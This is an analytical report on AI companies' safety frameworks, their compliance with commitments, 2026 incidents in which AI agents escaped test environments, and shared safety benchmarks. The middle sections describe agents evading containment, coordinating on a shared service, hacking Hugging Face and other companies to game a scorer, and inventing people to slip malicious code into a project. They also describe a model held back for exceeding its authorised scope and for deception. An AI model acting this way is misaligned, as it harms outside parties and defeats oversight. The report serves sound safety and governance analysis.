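| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm at a severe scale |

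CBRN-3 and High are similar, since both concern people with basic training. But OpenAI's threshold leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI lists separately as topics for research. OpenAI also compares models with the tools available in 2021, so a model cannot seem harmless merely because earlier chatbots gave the same help. Google DeepMind uses a similar baseline, a world without generative AI, but its threshold is based on expected harm. Its staff therefore have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, as well as what the model can teach them.

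The upper levels differ more. A model that sped up a state's existing weapons programme could reach Anthropic's CBRN-4 without enabling an expert to invent anything new, so it might not be Critical at OpenAI. The companies also use the word "critical" differently. At OpenAI it is the higher of two levels, while Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". At Meta it means the level of risk at which the company would stop development if it could not reduce the risk.

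Frontier safety frameworks share terms for their parts but not measurements. When two companies announce that their models have crossed a threshold, the models may not be equally dangerous, and the companies may not owe the public the same protection. Developers could partly fix this by also testing their models against each other's thresholds.

### Have companies kept their commitments?

The most careful study of compliance covers the White House commitments of 2023, which are older and looser than the frameworks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if its public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480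 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

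A company that scored zero may still have acted. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security practices secret. Some points also mean little. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated audio and images, but many of them make no audio or image models. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a government-run consortium, but it was unclear whether anyone shared information about risks there.

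Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. Forum members include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write safety documents, so membership itself may not explain the gap. The first group to sign the commitments also scored higher than the second, 69% to 45%. This looks like a selection effect, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study has no scores from before the companies signed, so it cannot show whether signing changed anything.

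In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic ranked first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, and no other company got more than a D. The institute also reported that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

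The index, too, scores mainly what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public policies, research and company statements, and on a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, because their customers add their own controls. That may explain a low grade for safeguards on a finished product, but Mistral could still publish a framework.

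The four companies with the best overall grades are the same four that acknowledged break-ins by their models in 2026. These companies also test their agents heavily and disclose more than most, so the overlap doesn't mean that good grades lead to break-ins. But the grades did not indicate which companies would have this problem, and the experts had finished collecting evidence before the break-ins became public.

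Some of the most relevant evidence is inside the companies, where neither study had access. In August 2026, for example, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team remained. An auditor could have settled the matter by checking who was doing the assessments, but a study of published policies would have missed any change.

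### Decisions that followed a threshold

There is better evidence that frameworks have affected particular decisions. Anthropic's policy groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added stricter security for the model's weights and filters aimed at requests for help with such weapons. Anthropic had specified both the danger and the response beforehand. Without a framework, a company with the same worries might have added the same filters, though probably with less pressure to have them ready by the release date.

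On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's agentic uses, including training. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given any model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited access to its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

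These measures had significant drawbacks, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen measures with fewer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

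But the framework was not OpenAI's only reason to act. The breach at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, and it was embarrassing enough that OpenAI might well have restricted Astra even without a framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both the breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as signs of growing risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) ties the restrictions on the released model directly to the Critical rating, so they are easier to credit to the framework than the new controls on training.

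It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI paused some training, including work related to Astra, but its August announcement stopped only internal activities that fell short of the new security requirements. The 2025 framework contains no Critical standard, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI seems to have worked out the standard while deciding whether Astra met it, which is a much weaker check than holding a model to a standard set in advance.

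### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release Astra's successor to the public. The reasons it gave suggest that it based the decision on tests other than the framework's, so this is probably not another success for the framework.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persist when a task gets difficult. Astra was less lazy than earlier models but apparently too willing to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than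 its predecessors.

None of this is a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which lists deception only under its research categories, as part of a model's tendency to undermine safeguards. Deception can still matter indirectly, because the framework requires that a High or Critical model's safeguards hold up against any such tendency that OpenAI discovers. That rule would have applied if GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI did not cite it in explaining the decision.

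In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that models must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI introduced new requirements for evidence of good behaviour after the Hugging Face breach, and wrote that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Internal alignment tests therefore most likely stopped the release. The framework's advisory group may have taken part in the decision, but the public evidence does not show that a framework threshold determined it.

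Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make it alone, because a competitor under the same financial pressure might choose differently. The case supports that view because OpenAI had not published a pass mark for staying within scope. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would hold its next model to the same standard.

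### Withdrawn promises and disputed rules

Frameworks are most useful when following them requires sacrifice, but companies have dropped some of the most demanding promises. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0, which dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers argued that this had undermined safety frameworks in general.

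The serious argument for Anthropic's change is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced models, and the pause may make the world no safer. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A rule that lapses when rivals are close behind will not apply when a company is most tempted to cut corners. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development dates from December 2025, so it is probably too favourable now.

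The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. For such models, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, in addition to the usual protections against misuse by people. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards and had therefore also broken SB 53.

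OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Its explanation of why a High cyber model could be dangerous mentions that a model with long-range autonomy might get around the systems that contain and monitor it. But the list of required safeguards doesn't include long-range autonomy as a condition, so the Midas Project's reading is more natural, even if OpenAI is sincere about what it meant. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. SB 53 could eventually let a court interpret the rule and judge compliance.

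### From changed decisions to fewer incidents

If a framework causes a company to add a safeguard or restrict a release, that is stronger evidence of influence than the company signing the framework. Showing that it prevented an incident would also require knowing that someone would have misused the model, that the safeguard or restriction would have stopped them, and that they would not have switched to another model. For example, the limits on GPT-6 Astra may have protected many systems, or attackers may have found what they needed elsewhere.

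Stronger safeguards may also only partly offset the risks of a more dangerous model. Jackson cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect harmful activity, so the tests measured the model's tendencies, not the protection users get. Even so, the safeguards Astra has under OpenAI's framework must contain more than earlier models' safeguards did, and incidents could increase even though OpenAI did what its framework required.

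When asked for proof that the frameworks work, their defenders can reasonably answer that a prevented catastrophe leaves no record. If ASL-3 filters stopped someone from building a biological weapon, the public would notice nothing unusual. It would also be foolish to wait for a catastrophe at a company without safeguards just to have a comparison.

Suppose, hypothetically, that frontier safety frameworks cut the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The benefit would be enormous, but the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to 95%. Nobody could detect that difference from the historical record, so a decade without a catastrophe would not show that the frameworks work.

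Developers see smaller events that could help show whether a framework works, such as when they block a request for help with a weapon or when monitors stop an agent partway through an attack. For each safeguard that a threshold triggered, a company could publish how many such attempts the safeguard stopped and use tests in a closed environment to estimate how many would have succeeded without it.

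## The 2026 escapes from test environments

The best-documented AI break-ins of 2026 began in test environments, most of which should have been closed. Developers test a model's cybersecurity abilities before releasing it. They usually switch off the filters that would block dangerous activity, to measure the model's full ability. The test environment may then be the only barrier between the model and other people's computers. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that models under test had attacked outsiders or tried to.

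### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access. But they shared a service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet.

The first signs of trouble came during training, two months before the breach. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on the shared service, and others began to do the same. By 26 May agents had used the service to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden access around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying there was no need.

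On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service, so the company took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

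The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and it told the public on 21 July.

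The independent figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

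OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's explanation is slightly different. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

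METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned repairs, so the account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI alone. That account is credible because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI's claims about the repairs deserve more caution.

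### Irregular's test environment

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. All three incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers.

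Anthropic told these models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so they did not have to break out of anything. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, a model attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one.

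Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That is a fair description of the open connection, but less so of the models' behaviour. In all four runs against the first company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. Only the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

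Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, again because a fictional target shared a real site's name. This was separate from the Hugging Face breach. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) reports that Irregular's spokesperson called it the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed.

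Google's case was the last to become public. In September the company confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, according to a report relayed on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular had stressed in August that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open. The lack of sophistication is hardly reassuring, since the models got into real companies by simple means.

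### AISI's runs with live internet access

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, to let the agents download tools and to test models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

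In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, so most of these actions count as near misses. AISI acknowledged that harm was sometimes avoided only narrowly and through human vigilance.

AISI also published the number of runs for the two models involved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. The gap between AISI's figures and Anthropic's is weak evidence about the models, because AISI gave every agent an open connection and a very hard task, while Anthropic did not say how many of its runs had an open connection. The comparison between the two models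 in AISI's tests is also shaky, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online.

### Containment practices before the breaches

Developers and testers largely agreed on how to measure a model's abilities, but much less on how to contain the model during testing. AISI describes disabled filters and open internet access as common practice in evaluations of ability. For containment, AISI had its own guidelines, which recommend fitting the test environment's isolation to the design of the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their own controls rather than a shared standard.

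After the breaches, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, decides on internet access, and sets rules for isolation, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. A containment standard would cover most of those points, so presumably no adequate one was in force. The breaches therefore show how organisations applied their own precautions, but they are poor evidence about whether containment standards work.

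| Precaution | Before the breaches | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation at OpenAI | No direct internet access | A shared service offered an indirect route |
| Isolation at Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular intended to have it | Neither noticed that the connection was open |
| Network limits at AISI | In use in its other evaluations | This evaluation allowed open access |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning at OpenAI | Covered many training runs and most internal coding agents | Did not cover these evaluations |
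| Response to alerts at OpenAI | Staff on call | Staff let the June run continue |

The monitoring failure is perhaps the least excusable, because OpenAI already had the tool and used it elsewhere. AISI, by contrast, had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. A written standard can have the same weakness if nobody updates it.

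Broken tasks contributed to escapes at three of the organisations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The Claude model attacked the real company after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. A rule requiring testers to confirm that every task is solvable would be easy to adopt and might prevent some escapes. It would not prevent all of them, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

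### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault affects several systems that seem independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each run their own test environment, and each has a 5% chance per year of leaving it open to the internet. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four make the mistake in the same year is one in 160,000. If one supplier runs all four environments and has the same 5% chance of leaving them all open, the chance is one in 20.

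The average number of affected developers is the same in both cases, 0.2 a year. A shared supplier therefore doesn't have to make developers less safe on average, but it makes a simultaneous failure far more likely. One advantage is that a single repair can protect every customer. Relying on a careful specialist may well be safer than having each developer build its own environment, provided someone checks the specialist's work. Anthropic acknowledged that either side could have prevented its incidents by testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the runs.

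A written standard can spread an error in the same way. If every developer had followed a rule that banned only direct internet access, they could all have left open the kind of indirect route that OpenAI's agents found. OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping controls that work independently, so that no single failure allows an escape. Independence is essential because two barriers that rely on the same faulty service offer little more protection than one.

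Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had breaches in Irregular's environment, but a single configuration error may have caused them all. These breaches are therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than four independent ones would be. The Hugging Face breach and AISI's case had separate causes.

### Whether disclosure uncovered other breaches

| Case | Breach or attempt | Discovery | Publication | What led to the discovery |
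|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | An internal alert and Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Anthropic, at Irregular | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | – | 29 July | 4 August | Notice from Irregular |
| Meta, at Irregular | – | – | 5 August | Notice from Irregular |
| Google, at Irregular | May | – | September | – |
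| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | AISI's own security monitoring |

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that disclosure by one company can uncover incidents at another. Anthropic says it started the review in response to OpenAI's announcement. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second. The earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not detected anything either. Anthropic already had the transcripts, and OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to search them.

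Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Meta also learned of its breach from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. The timing suggests that Anthropic's discovery led to these notices. If so, OpenAI learned of another breach by one of its models partly because, eight days earlier, it had publicly disclosed the first.

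Hugging Face's disclosure had helped OpenAI in a similar way. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. Without Hugging Face's report, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to learn what its agents had done.

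Disclosure worked less well in other cases. AISI began its runs with open internet access on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment, so AISI may not have seen the relevance to an open one. Google confirmed the breaches at least a month after Irregular's error became public. Google either took that long to find them or knew about them and waited.

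There is much less evidence that sharing prevented new breaches, although Irregular paused its evaluations and corrected the error once it knew. Irregular is also preparing a white paper on containment, and OpenAI plans to contribute. The paper could make Irregular's fix a shared practice if other testers adopt it.

### Pauses, tighter isolation and outside assessors

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a summary written by software,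 also mentions a temporary halt in training.

OpenAI's more durable changes are to how it runs tests. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools. When one of the most serious alerts comes in, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff could let the run continue while they looked into an alert.

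OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is some evidence of a stronger safeguard, but OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, catching the July attack is weaker evidence that they would catch a new one. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for customers can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for customers, but it doesn't solve the problem of testing models without those protections.

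AISI is building real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also checking that its tasks have a permitted solution. On 1 October, AISI (2026) published an update on the changes it had made and the work remaining.

Outside assessment has also expanded. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations soon after California sued it. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

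- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

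OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. Anthropic has arranged for specialists from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company and monitor its development practices, according to ITPro.

These assessors should be able to see much more than METR could in six days, and before something goes wrong. But as ITPro describes their assignments, none of the four at OpenAI is specifically assigned to test whether evaluation environments are closed or to inspect suppliers such as Irregular. An assessor could therefore evaluate a model's intentions well without noticing that its test environment has an open internet connection.

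Who controls the published findings also matters. METR wrote that, while investigating the Hugging Face breach, it knew its work could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, and that the law should require this after severe incidents. METR has called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

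### Incidents after the changes

In another escape at OpenAI on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

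This escape happened despite the new controls, but it was much less serious than the July breach. OpenAI also reported it within about five days, whereas agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May before the company disclosed anything. Faster detection may have kept the escape small, though one case can't establish that. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

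The published figures don't allow a before-and-after comparison of incident rates. OpenAI has not said how many runs it did before and after the changes, and the pauses reduced that number by an unknown amount. It also extended its monitoring, so it should now find escapes it would have missed in May. The models changed too, and GPT-6 Astra was more prone than its predecessors to unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations.

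Anthropic is in a better position to make the comparison because it has published how many runs it reviewed. Suppose it reviewed another 141,006 similar runs and found no breaches. If the six earlier runs with breaches had been independent and nothing had improved, the chance of that result would be about 0.25%. But four of those six runs involved the same exercise and the same victim. Counting those four as one incident leaves three independent incidents, and the chance rises to about 5%. If all three incidents count as one event because they share a single misconfiguration, the chance rises to about 37%, and the clean review would be very weak evidence of improvement.

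Faults that testers find before a run starts would be more informative because there should be more of them. If developers and suppliers checked every environment for open connections and recorded the results the same way, they could measure whether containment was improving without waiting for another company to be hacked.

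## Common tests of models

Most published figures on model safety come from the model's own developer, which chooses the test, runs it and decides which results to release. A shared test runs several companies' models on the same tasks under the same rules, so buyers can compare them and researchers can see whether safeguards improve from one generation to the next. Better scores are evidence of stronger safeguards, but they do not yet show that incidents have become less frequent.

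### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

One of the most elaborate shared tests is AILuminate, which MLCommons developed with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that makes testing tools. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides dangerous answers into 12 categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or financial advice.

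MLCommons hired three suppliers to write 24,000 prompts. Half are a practice set for developers, and the other half are the official test, which MLCommons keeps secret. In some prompts the imaginary user asks directly for something dangerous, and in others the user tries tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. The chatbot receives one message and gives one answer, so the test misses problems that emerge only over a long conversation.

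A panel of language models then marks each answer as violating the rules or not. MLCommons uses several graders because a single one might favour its own developer's models. People check a small share of the verdicts. The score is the percentage of violating answers, and the grade depends mostly on how that score compares with a reference system's. The reference score is the worse of the scores of the two best performers among small, fairly open models.

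| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference |
| Fair | From one and a half to just under three times the reference |
| Poor | At least three times the reference |

A second version of the test adds jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give output its safeguards are meant to block. Judging by the cut-offs on the results chart in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the reference system gave violating answers to about 15.4% of prompts. A chatbot that gave violating answers to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts would therefore be graded Good. Of the 39 chatbots tested, 35 got a lower grade with jailbreaks than without them, and none did better than Good. MLCommons did not name the chatbots, so buyers can't use these results to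 choose one.

Relative grades help a buyer choose among current systems, but they are a poor measure of progress. If the reference system's share of violating answers drops from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that stays at 2% falls from Good to Fair. If every model became twice as safe, most grades would stay the same. To tell whether safeguards are improving, a researcher needs the underlying percentages, measured with the same prompts and graders each time.

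The graders are also unreliable. For the jailbreak version, MLCommons reports that they pass 17.1% of violating answers as safe and flag 29.7% of safe answers as violating. The second figure can't apply to ordinary answers, because even a chatbot that gave only safe answers would then score 29.7%, about twice the reference system's score. MLCommons may have measured the errors on a sample of difficult answers. It warns that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

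### Different results from the same model

Common software can remove some of the differences in how testers run evaluations. AISI released Inspect, an open-source toolkit for evaluations, in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them (for example, with tools or in several steps), and a "scorer" that marks the result by matching text or using another model. Inspect also keeps a log, so a second institute can repeat the test or check the marking. But it doesn't define a passing score, and two institutes can still run the same tasks with different settings.

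Government AI institutes have studied how much those settings matter. Their international network ran joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. A third exercise covered AI agents, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives its publication date as 17 July 2025. The institutes kept the models anonymous because they were mainly studying the testing method, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

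Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 158 tasks with simulated tools, first in English and then in eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. A third kind was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

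UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40% in English, slightly higher than in the other languages overall, though English was not ahead for every agent and type of task. The two agents' highest pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%. With only 158 tasks, chance can move a pass rate of 40% by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

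These rates are far below the roughly 99% that models reached in an earlier exercise with chat questions. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request and, in the third kind of task, if it couldn't operate the tools, so a clumsy agent could get a low safety score without harming anyone. The two exercises also used different models and topics. Still, it is plausible that models which refuse to explain a fraud are less careful when someone gives them the tools and tells them to commit it.

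Two language models marked the agents' work and disagreed with human markers on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In most languages the models were more lenient because they missed inconsistencies that people noticed. Disagreement this large can easily exceed the difference between two agents. Human markers also disagree with each other, and Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), in a follow-up test of leaks in routine work where nobody attacks the agent, attributed some of this inconsistency to differing opinions about the task and its context.

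AISI led the cybersecurity part, in which institutes ran two other models on standard hacking tasks and changed the settings.

| What the institutes changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | One model's accuracy fell as temperature rose; the other's hardly changed |
| Limit on the text a model could process per attempt, doubled to 5 million tokens (word fragments) | Almost no additional successes |
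| The wording of one instruction, or the removal of one tool | No significant effect on the overall success rate |

Small changes to prompt wording therefore mattered less than one might expect, at least for these two models. Faulty test environments were a bigger problem. The models ran into bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The institutes did not treat those tasks as impossible, because the models could have worked around the bugs. Still, the scores may understate the models' abilities, which is a worse error than overstating them in a test of dangerous capabilities.

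### Tests by competitors and independent groups

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its outer filters so that the other could test the model itself. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined far fewer but made more mistakes.

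Whether the Claude models did better on that test depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. The companies never had to agree on this, because each brought its own tests. All the models tested are now old. The exercise was a useful check by people with no reason to favor the models, but it did not create a common standard.

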